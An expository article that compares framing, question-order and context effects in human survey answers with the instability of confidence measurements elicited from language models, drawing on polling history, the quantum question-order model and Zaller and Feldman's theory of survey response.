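# Framing Effects and Constructed Answers in Human Judgment as a Guide to Prompt-Dependent Confidence in Language Models

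## What is being compared when a model's confidence is likened to a survey answer?

People's answers to survey questions depend partly on the wording of the question, the questions before it and the form the answer must take. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, show comparable effects when researchers try to measure their confidence in a claim. Some philosophers and computer scientists treat this instability as a reason to doubt that the models have degrees of belief at all. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on what the same kind of instability shows about people.

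In a 1948 poll, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. Similarly, a language model can give one probability to the answer "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and a different one after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Keeling and Street (2024) use this pair of wordings in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* to argue that we can't simply read a degree of belief off such a probability. In both cases the answer changes although the issue being asked about does not. But the pollster kept the question's wording and changed what came before it, whereas the model's question was itself reworded. The poll also asked for an opinion on a policy, while the model's question has a correct answer (David Fincher did direct the film).

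### Credences and language models

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is almost sure that Paris is in France has a credence near 1 in that proposition. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing very strongly that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance of it. A credence applies to a proposition, which is what a sentence states, rather than to the sentence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" express the same proposition, so one credence should cover both.

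Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists think it is a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour, while behaviourists think it is a number that a theorist works out from a person's choices. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean the mental state, because their evidence consists of reports and answer frequencies rather than consistent choices.

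Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person or a model to reveal a belief or a degree of confidence. With people, economists can pay for honesty. Under a scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a person who reports the number x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If the person's credence is p, the expected payment is

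p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The slope of this expression in x is 2(p − x), so the payment is highest when the report is honest, at x = p. A language model cannot receive the money. Ordinary opinion polls do not pay for accuracy either, so a model's reported confidence resembles a survey answer in this respect.

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies as input. To produce a reply, software draws a token from the output probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict large quantities of text and then adjust it further, often using human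 ratings of its replies. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to output a credence, so researchers who want one have to infer it.

### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a person's or model's confidence is to ask for it. The answer, called stated confidence, is a probability or confidence level given in words or numbers, such as "75%" in reply to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

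Another method uses token probability, the probability that the model assigns to a particular next token. The researcher puts a yes-or-no question in the prompt and looks up the probability of "Yes". A model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed", however, and it can avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to a proposition p, which they write as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and define the model's credence as

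cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If the probability of assent is 0.6, of dissent 0.2 and of evasion 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Keeling and Street object that such a ratio leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 runs out of 100, the share suggests a confidence of about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the share for Fincher suggests 0.4. These counts depend on a setting called temperature, written T. The model computes a score x for each token, and the software converts the score of token k into a probability by the formula

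p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and a hundred runs will give a hundred identical answers even if the scores were close. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

A survey respondent can state a confidence, and an interviewer can ask again, but token probability has no counterpart in a survey. It is no more fixed than the other two measures. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given to factual questions and measured the probability of the same answers after different preceding text. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and its probability. Most of the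 change in how token probability compared with stated confidence came from the instruction in the prompt. The increase may be partly because a model told to reply with a short guess will put more probability on short guesses, whatever information it holds about the facts. But the ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and the probabilities measured after the original prompt separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

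Different methods of measuring a model's confidence also don't reliably agree with one another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with agreement among sampled answers, or with a signal the researchers decoded from the models' internal states (0.086 overall, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking). These models are weak by current standards, but the result is a reason to specify how "the model's confidence" was measured.

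### Four sources of variation

Two readings of confidence in the same proposition may differ because of chance, the wording of the question, its context, or the required form of the answer.

**Random variation** is the difference that remains between answers when the question is identical. A person who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60% may say 65% an hour later, having learned nothing new. A model's reply can vary because the software draws tokens at random, though sometimes it varies very little. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and 95% of its answers were the same in all five runs. Its forecasts still broke the rules of probability, and averaging the five runs helped only modestly, so chance was not the main cause of these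 errors.

**Rewording** a description can change the answer even when the facts or options stay the same, which is called a framing effect. For example, people tend to judge an operation more favourably if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Framing effects violate description invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions receive the same judgment. In an example from *FramingQA* (2026), a model classifying a user's query answered "Yes" to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

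Some researchers use "framing effect" more narrowly. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reserves it for shifts in a consistent direction and treats undirected instability as general prompt sensitivity. This matters in practice because averaging over many wordings can cancel undirected variation but will not remove a shift that most of the wordings share.

Finding two truly equivalent descriptions is also harder than it looks. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are no evidence of failure if a reader could fairly interpret the paraphrases differently. An experiment on people in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Across 2,400 judgments, participants' acceptance of false claims varied with the framing (p = 0.038), while their acceptance of true claims showed no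 reliable change. But the framings included appeals to prestige and to consensus, and a reader may reasonably treat consensus as some evidence, so the effect may partly be a response to information.

Rewording a prompt does not always change a model's reported confidence much. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways on 100 queries, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This is somewhat reassuring, but the correlation would be just as high if one wording lowered every score by the same amount, and only the request for a confidence score was reworded, not the factual question.

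**Surrounding context** is everything that accompanies a question, such as earlier questions, earlier conversation or added text. A context effect is a change in an answer caused by that context, as in the poll about reporters. Even an irrelevant remark can affect a model's answers. When Andrews and Sarkar added "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their prompts, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent, meaning that they followed the rules of probability less closely. Order can also matter. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), a model's probabilities stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, but not when the evidence was moved to a different place in the prompt.

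Some effects of context are reasonable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. The shift is large, but debates contain arguments, which should be able to change a position. The remark about the phone battery is a cleaner test because it has no bearing on the stock.

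**Response format** is the form an answer must take. Someone who ticks "fairly confident" on one questionnaire might write 90% on another, and then turn down a bet that a 90% chance would make attractive. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and through a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The correlations between the three formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for agreement.

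Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is above zero whenever p is greater than two thirds. A model that states 90% should therefore always answer. Yet when the models stated 90 or more, they passed instead of answering 26.8% of the time. Crowding partly explains the low correlations, because about seven in eight of the numerical answers were 90 or higher and left little variation to correlate, but the passes are harder to explain.

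Even the choice of numerical scale affects the confidence a model states. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of models' answers on the usual 0–100 scale, and that stated confidence tracked correctness better on a 0–20 scale.

### The demand for the same answer

A system that has credences should give the same confidence however and wherever anyone asks, unless it has learned something relevant in between. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) expresses the requirement about wording as F(P) = F(Q), where P and Q are paraphrases of one forecasting question and F is the forecaster's probability. The exception for new information is there because credences should respond to evidence, though some may be more stable than others when it arrives. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief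 Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They take each of the other propositions the model does not reject as given, and score a belief's stability by the share that leave it above a threshold. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject they tested. A model that gives up a belief under challenge may therefore have held it, but with little support.

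The demand could mean two different things. One is that a system must meet it to have credences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein take this view. For something inside a model to count as belief-like, they require that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that researchers extract. They note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat some coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. On this view, if a system strongly supports "seven is larger than two" and rejects "two is smaller than seven", there is no good answer to what it believes about the two numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as a matter of degree and say that people satisfy it imperfectly but well enough.

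The demand may instead be a standard of good performance. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, call a method of estimating confidence robust if

|f(y, x, t) − f(y, x, t′)| ≤ ε

for any two equivalent prompts t and t′, where x is the question, y the model's answer, f the estimated confidence and ε a small tolerance. This says nothing about whether the model has credences. It says that an estimate which jumps about is a poor guide for users. On two sets of questions, the ten methods they tested scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on average, where 1 means no variation, although the researchers reworded only the instructions and left the questions alone. High scores of this sort can be cheap. A method that returned 0.7 for everything would score a perfect 1, and stated confidence, which scored 0.98 and 0.99, hardly changed when the answer itself changed its meaning. A useful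 standard has to ask for steadiness under rewording together with movement when the content changes.

What a failure implies depends on whether the model fails a condition for having credences or only a standard of performance. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster, to which norms of rationality do not apply, with a person who has contradictory beliefs and so falls short of those norms. A model that fails the condition for having credences is like the toaster, while one that fails only the standard of performance may be like the person. The fault could also lie in the elicitation, if the model has credences that current methods do not detect.

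The reply from human inconsistency is that people's answers also change with wording, order and format, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no degrees of belief. Such instability therefore cannot by itself show that models have none.

Three kinds of evidence bear on this reply. The first is how much people's and models' answers change when a researcher alters the same question in the same way. The second is whether the answers scatter around a value that averaging over wordings and occasions can recover, and whether that value predicts anything else the person or model does. The third is what causes the changes, since two changes of equal size can have different causes. Survey researchers have about eighty years of results on the size of the changes in people.

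## How much do people's answers change with the wording and order of questions?

Survey researchers measure these effects with split-sample experiments. They randomly split a sample in half and give each half a different form of the questionnaire, for example with two questions in opposite orders. Because the split is random, the halves should hold nearly the same opinions, and a difference in their answers larger than sampling error must come from the form. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to six percentage points.

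### Questions about two sides

In the 1948 poll about communist reporters, 37% of Americans were willing to admit them when that question came first, and 73% when it followed the question about American reporters in Russia. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it awkward for people to refuse the other side a right they have just claimed for their own. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two sociologists who ran many such experiments in the 1970s, repeated this one in 1980 and found a smaller effect, with 55% saying yes when the question came first and 75% when it came second. The effect shrank mostly because people who were asked about communist reporters first were less hostile to them than in 1948.

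Leaving sampling error aside, a gap of 36 points means that at least 36% of people would have answered differently on the other form. We can't tell which people, because nobody answered both forms. We also can't tell how many would have changed in total, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The 1948 percentages would look the same if 63% of people would have switched from no to yes and 27% from yes to no. For the same reason, order may have affected some people even when the two halves have identical percentages. Some people also give different answers to an identical question in repeated interviews, so a person who switched might have done so without any change of form.

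In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) repeated two old American experiments on question order with 25,640 people in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015. One was a 1947 Gallup poll that asked whether labor unions and businesses should be free to spend money on election campaigns. In that poll, support for spending by businesses was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it followed the question about unions, while support for spending by unions was 23% when asked about first and 16% when asked about second. The American repeat in 2014 found the same pattern with smaller effects. Support was 5.1 points higher for businesses and 5.6 points lower for unions when the question about them came second.

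Evenhandedness should matter only where people favour one side to begin with, and the results from other countries largely fit this. In Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where unions were more popular, support for businesses was four to six points higher when the question about them came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, unions gained about five points from coming second. The four samples from Germany, Norway and Sweden that had no clear preference showed no order effect. Only Iceland did not fit, since Icelanders preferred businesses but gave unions no more support after the question about businesses.

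The other experiment concerned abortion and had larger effects. In 1979, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, but only 48% said so after a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious birth defect. Stark and colleagues found a drop of 10.2 points in one of their two American samples and 5.5 points in the other. The smaller drop was too small to rule out chance in a sample of about a thousand. They also found a drop of about 21 points in each of two separate German samples, and Japan was the only country with no reliable drop. The order of the questions barely affected support for abortion in the case of a birth defect.

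One explanation of this result is that wanting no more children looks like a weak reason beside a serious birth defect. Another is that people who have already answered the question about birth defects assume the next one is about women with other reasons. Both explanations require people to find the birth defect the better reason. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the two reasons got about equal support when each came first, and the effect still appeared. The abortion effect is one of the most reliable in survey research, but its cause is still unclear.

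### Wording and the order of the choices

Changing one verb can affect answers as much as changing the order of questions. In 1940, Elmo Roper's polling firm asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked a comparable group whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 75% and 54%. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, far fewer people wanted to restrict such speeches, but a gap of roughly 20 points remained.

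Not allowing something means forbidding it, so the two questions are about the same policy. But "forbid" sounds harsher, and someone mildly opposed to the speeches may be unwilling either to forbid them or to say the country should allow them. Bregje Holleman, a Dutch linguist, later concluded that both wordings measure the same attitude, but that people need a stronger opinion to say yes to "forbid" than to say no to "allow".

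Even the numbers printed on a scale can change people's answers. *Survey Research*, a review by Krosnick (1999), describes how respondents take these numbers as a clue to what the researcher means. In a German survey by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in 1991, 34% of people placed their success in life in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 10, but only 13% did so when the eleven points were numbered from −5 to 5. Respondents apparently took negative numbers to mean failure and low positive numbers to mean only a lack of success.

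The order of answer options tends to have smaller effects. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names on the ballot between precincts, so its elections are a large natural experiment. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick analysed 118 races from 1992 and found reliable name-order effects in about half of them. Candidates nearly always did better when listed first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The advantage was greater where the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Voters who recognise a party have less need to settle for the first acceptable name.

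Respondents satisfice when they stop at an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Krosnick treats this as a common explanation for many effects of questionnaire design. Respondents reading a printed list are more likely to choose early options. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the last options often gain instead because they are the easiest to remember.

### Education and strong opinions

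Education seems to give people little, if any, protection from these order effects. Educated people might be less susceptible if they think of fairness without prompting, and so answer the question about communist reporters the same way in either position. Some earlier studies did find larger effects of this kind among the less educated, but Stark and colleagues mostly did not. Only two of the 44 statistical tests in their campaign spending experiment showed a reliable difference by education, as did three of the 56 in their abortion experiment, about as many as chance would produce. When they pooled all the countries, the abortion effect appeared weaker among educated people, but the difference was only just significant in a sample of almost 24,000.

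Strong opinions also do little to reduce these effects. In 1988, Krosnick and Schuman examined a large set of survey experiments and compared people with strong or certain views to people without them. Those with strong opinions were less likely to move to a middle option when the form offered one, but most other changes in wording and order shifted their answers about as much as everyone else's. This is some evidence against the idea that question effects come only from people who have no real view and make one up.

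Comparisons between groups are much steadier than the percentages. When Stark and colleagues correlated each country's answers in one order with its answers in the other, the correlations for the four questions ran from 0.91 to 0.99. Either questionnaire would therefore give nearly the same ranking of countries by support for legal abortion. But the order might affect whether a majority of Americans appear to favour it for a woman who wants no more children, since support in the smaller American sample was 56% with one order and 51% with the other.

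### Clinton and Gore

On September 6–7, 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were each honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) report the results in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. Gore therefore led by 18 points when each man came first but by only 3 when each came second. For halves of this size, Clinton's gain is barely larger than sampling error could explain, and the evidence for Gore's drop is slightly stronger.

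This is assimilation, because the judgment of the second man moved towards the judgment of the first. In a contrast effect, the second judgment moves away from the first. Gallup found one in March 1995, when it asked the same question about two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, Gingrich's rating was 48% when he came first and 41% when he came after Dole. Dole's rose slightly, from 69% when he came first to 71% after Gingrich. A common account is that people assimilate things they see as belonging together, such as a president and his vice president, and contrast things they see as rivals or as different in kind. Predicting which pairs people will see as alike is harder.

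Question order can also move both answers in the same direction. In a June 1996 poll, Americans answered one question about whether many white people dislike black people and another about whether many black people dislike white people. They were ten to twelve percentage points more likely to say yes to either question when it came second. In a July 1999 poll about whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, support for each player was about 12 points lower when his question came second.

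The table of answer combinations in the Clinton and Gore poll leaves out people who gave no opinion, so ratings calculated from it differ slightly from the published ones.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both men are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is honest | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is honest | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is honest | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The order of the questions hardly changed the share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men. That share was 0.0447 + 0.1767 = 0.221 when Clinton came first and 0.0255 + 0.1991 = 0.225 when Gore came first. It stayed nearly the same because starting with Gore raised the share who called both men honest by almost as much as it lowered the share who called neither honest.

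Wang and Busemeyer had predicted this from a mathematical model. They call the prediction the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For any questions A and B with yes-or-no answers, it requires that

P_AB(A yes, B no) + P_AB(A no, B yes) = P_BA(A yes, B no) + P_BA(A no, B yes),

where P_AB is the probability of a pair of answers when A comes first and P_BA the probability when B does. The equality allows order effects on each question. What it rules out is a change in how often the two answers differ.

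Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested this equality on 72 datasets in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. According to Inside Science, these were four Gallup polls, 66 Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011, and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The equality held closely overall. If it were exact, any change in how often people said yes to A and no to B would come with an equal and opposite change in how often they said no to A and yes to B, a correlation of −1. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, report a correlation of −0.82 across the 70 national surveys.

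That is a good result for a prediction with no adjustable numbers, but some of the 72 datasets test it more strictly than others. If the order of two questions has no effect, the answers differ equally often in both orders and the equality holds automatically. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, analysed the same data using a measure that adds up the changes in two combinations of answers, such as "both" and "neither". The Clinton and Gore poll scores about 0.15 on that measure. Only 17 of the 72 datasets scored above 0.1, so most of the evidence for the equality comes from a minority of datasets. Large order effects are also less common than the famous examples suggest, and answers usually change only a little when pollsters reverse two neighbouring questions.

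### What the equality says about mechanism

The model behind the equality borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, though Busemeyer and Wang are not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer. In the simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one on a flat surface. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles, and the probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's length along that answer's axis. Answering turns the arrow onto the axis of the answer given, and the next question starts from there. If the angle between the two questions' "yes" axes is θ, the probability that the second answer differs from the first is sin²θ, whatever the first answer was. The probability of disagreement is therefore the same in both orders.

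In an illustration by Wang and Busemeyer, the axes are 45 degrees apart and the arrow starts closer to "yes" for Gore. The share of "yes" answers is then 96% for Gore and 70% for Clinton when each is asked about first, but 50% for both when asked about second. This reproduces the narrowing gap, though not the real percentages.

The flat version cannot fit the poll. It implies that people who said yes about Clinton were as likely to give a different answer about Gore as people who said no, but about 8% of those who said yes did so, compared with 38% of those who said no. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations for models in which each answer has only one dimension, and most of the existing data violate them. Versions with more dimensions still imply the QQ equality and escape the stricter test, but they are also harder to refute.

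A successful prediction is evidence for a model only if rival models would not have made it. Wang and Busemeyer argue that ordinary probability models do not generally imply the equality, which is true, but some simple ones do. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, which proposes the equality as a test for language models, proves it for people who sometimes just repeat themselves. Suppose that with probability r a person gives the second question the same answer as the first, and otherwise answers as if it had come first. If a and b are the probabilities of saying yes to A and B in first place, the two answers differ with probability

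(1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so it doesn't depend on question order. The "yes" rate for B still shifts by r(a − b) when B comes second. When asked about first, Clinton was rated at 50% and Gore at 68% in the published data. With r = 0.4, Clinton should gain about 7 points when asked about second and Gore should lose about 7, which is close to what Gallup found.

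Simple repetition cannot fully explain order effects, however. It always pulls the second answer towards the first, so it cannot produce the contrast between Gingrich and Dole. It also implies that order effects should be larger when the two first-place ratings are further apart, but Kang notes that the correlation between effect size and this gap was only 0.04 in the data collected by Wang and colleagues. In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder describe a broader class of models in which people repeat choices. These models yield the equality, or make it very likely, and account for the data about as well as the quantum model does. Kellen and colleagues also warn that pooling respondents as if they were alike can lead researchers to wrongly reject some of these models.

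Costello and Watts offer another explanation, based on ordinary probability. In their model, people judge a claim by recalling examples, and examples recalled for one question are more likely to be recalled for the next. Saying yes to B should therefore raise the "yes" rate for A when the two go together and lower it when they conflict. This model implies the equality and, unlike the quantum model, predicts the direction of each effect. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.41 across the datasets and at 0.71 across the 17 with large effects. Those correlations somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the predictions are calculated partly from the answers they are meant to explain, those given to the question asked second.

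The equality failed clearly for the two baseball players. Respondents gave different answers about the two men 34% of the time when asked about Rose first and 19% when asked about Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer say that their model predicts this failure, because the interviewer gave some background about each man before his question, so the previous answer was not the only thing that had changed. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question, in which case the equality should hold. Without a rule for what counts as part of a question, the quantum model can explain the equality whether it holds or fails.

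A more direct way to test the quantum model is to ask A, then B, then A again. In everyday polling, most people would presumably repeat their first answer to A. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, pointed out that the standard quantum model cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect, because answering B should have unsettled the answer to A. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran the experiment with 325 people on 12 sets of issues and reported that answers to A became less certain after B. People can also remember their first answer and repeat it to save effort or look consistent. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) therefore adds respondents who answer the repeated question from memory, alongside others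 who judge it afresh. The extended model keeps the equality for the first two answers, but it can fit many rates of repetition at the third unless researchers can independently tell who is answering from memory and who is judging afresh.

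## Do people have an opinion before they are asked?

Many people change their answers even when the question and its context stay the same. In 1980 the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, interviewed the same people in January and June. The questions included whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should provide fewer services to save money. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) sorts the answers to each question into two opposing sides, a middle position and "unsure". Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

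Most of the changes were smaller than a full reversal. On Russia, 13% of people switched sides, and the others who changed their answers moved into or out of the middle or the "unsure" group. Few people seem to have changed their minds permanently. In surveys that interviewed people three to five times, nearly all of the change looked random.

### Answers without attitudes

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many respondents had no real attitude on the issues and politely picked an answer almost at random. His evidence came from Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. If a share s of people always give the same answer and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who repeat their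 answer is

s + (1 − s)/2.

For this to equal 13/20, s must be 0.3, which would leave seven people in ten without an attitude.

Converse also noticed that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their answers in the last interview as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. A model in which some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random fitted this pattern almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse acknowledged that a few people had really changed sides.

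These figures fit other explanations too. If nobody had a fixed answer, but everyone leaned towards one side and gave that answer 77% of the time, people would repeat an answer with probability 0.77² + 0.23², which is again about 65%. An old answer would also predict the next one as well as a recent answer would. A third interview would hardly help distinguish the two accounts, since both imply that just under half of people give the same answer all three times.

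Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions cause most of the variation in their answers. His view rests on statistical corrections for unstable answers. Zaller and Feldman found both explanations incomplete. Converse had later described attitudes as more or less "crystallised", but researchers had measured crystallisation only through the stability it was supposed to explain. "Measurement error" made up half or more of the variance in typical answers, but nobody had explained what caused it.

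### Working out an answer

Meanwhile, some psychologists had begun to study how people arrive at an answer. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides the process into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and match the judgment to one of the available options.

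An earlier question can interfere with any of these steps. It can make some beliefs easier to recall, or supply a standard for the judgment, such as the norm of evenhandedness in the poll about communist reporters. To show that it can also change how people understand a later question, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill and 55% said they didn't know. After unrelated questions, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% didn't know. Apparently some people took the bill for a measure against inflation. In a second experiment on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

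Tourangeau and Rasinski still think of an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings, images and experiences in long-term memory. People seldom recall all of it during an interview, and what comes to mind most easily may not be what matters most to them. A stable network can therefore produce unreliable answers. They also allow that some people with well-formed views simply recall an overall verdict, such as "I'm against abortion".

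The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges went further and described attitudes as "temporary constructs", which people form when asked, using a large and conflicting store of material. Koriat and Adiv (2011) summarise this research as showing that people who try to explain their feelings often construct a new attitude out of reasons that are plausible and easy to recall. *Attitude Construction* (Schwarz, 2007) defends the general view that attitudes are judgments people form when they need them. Both sides think people already have relevant material in memory before an interview. Part of their disagreement is about the word "attitude", which Tourangeau and Rasinski use for that material and Wilson and Hodges use for the judgment people form from it.

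### Three axioms

Zaller and Feldman turned these ideas into a theory simple enough to test on opinion surveys. Its basic unit is the consideration, a reason for favouring one side of an issue. For example, someone who thinks of Pentagon waste while answering a question about defence spending has recalled a consideration against more spending.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) explain survey answers with three axioms. The ambivalence axiom is that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. The response axiom is that people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The accessibility axiom is that recall is partly a matter of chance, but people are somewhat more likely to recall considerations they have thought about recently.

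For example, suppose that 60% of the considerations in a person's memory favour a policy. The person recalls three at random and sides with the majority. The probability of a yes is the probability that all three are favourable plus the probability that exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The person therefore says yes about 65% of the time. The probability that they give the same answer in two separate interviews is 0.648² + 0.352², or about 54%, barely above the 50% expected from a coin toss. If an earlier question guarantees that one favourable consideration comes to mind, the person says no only if the other two are both unfavourable, so the probability of a yes rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If the guaranteed consideration is unfavourable, the probability of a yes falls to 0.6² = 36%.

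The same calculation for other cases shows where answers should be steady and where they shouldn't.

| Favourable considerations | Number recalled | Says yes | Repeats an answer | Says yes if one favourable consideration is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 60% | 3 | 65% | 54% | 84% |
| 60% | 11 | 75% | 63% | 83% |
| 90% | 3 | 97% | 95% | 99% |

Zaller and Feldman derived 17 predictions from their axioms, and the table illustrates several of them. A person's answers should vary between interviews around a stable lean. Answers should be steadier among people who follow politics, because they can recall more considerations, and among people in general on issues close to daily life. Earlier questions should mostly affect people whose considerations are mixed. In an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman thought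 the evidence slightly favoured a single dominant consideration over a weighing of many. The axioms cover both cases, since the average of one consideration is that consideration.

The theory also covers influences besides earlier questions, such as the interviewer. In 1986 a New York Times poll found that 37% of Black Americans approved of President Reagan, while a Washington Post poll soon afterwards found 23%. The Post had used Black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. On Zaller and Feldman's account, this made considerations about race more salient. But some respondents may instead have hidden their approval of Reagan from a Black interviewer, and the two percentages fit either explanation.

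### What people had in mind

To find out what considerations people had, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers question 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. The questions were about government guarantees of jobs and a good standard of living, aid to Black Americans, and the level of government services. Interviewers asked half the sample to answer each question and then say what had gone through their minds. For the other half, they read out each question and asked what its main ideas brought to mind before taking an answer.

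People who had to stop and think before answering made about four relevant comments per issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two. This is evidence that most respondents have something to draw on, although people can talk about an issue without caring much about it. Over the two interviews, roughly three quarters of this group showed some ambivalence on each issue, compared with 36% to 48% of people who explained an answer they had already given. The second group was presumably giving reasons for the answer rather than everything they knew.

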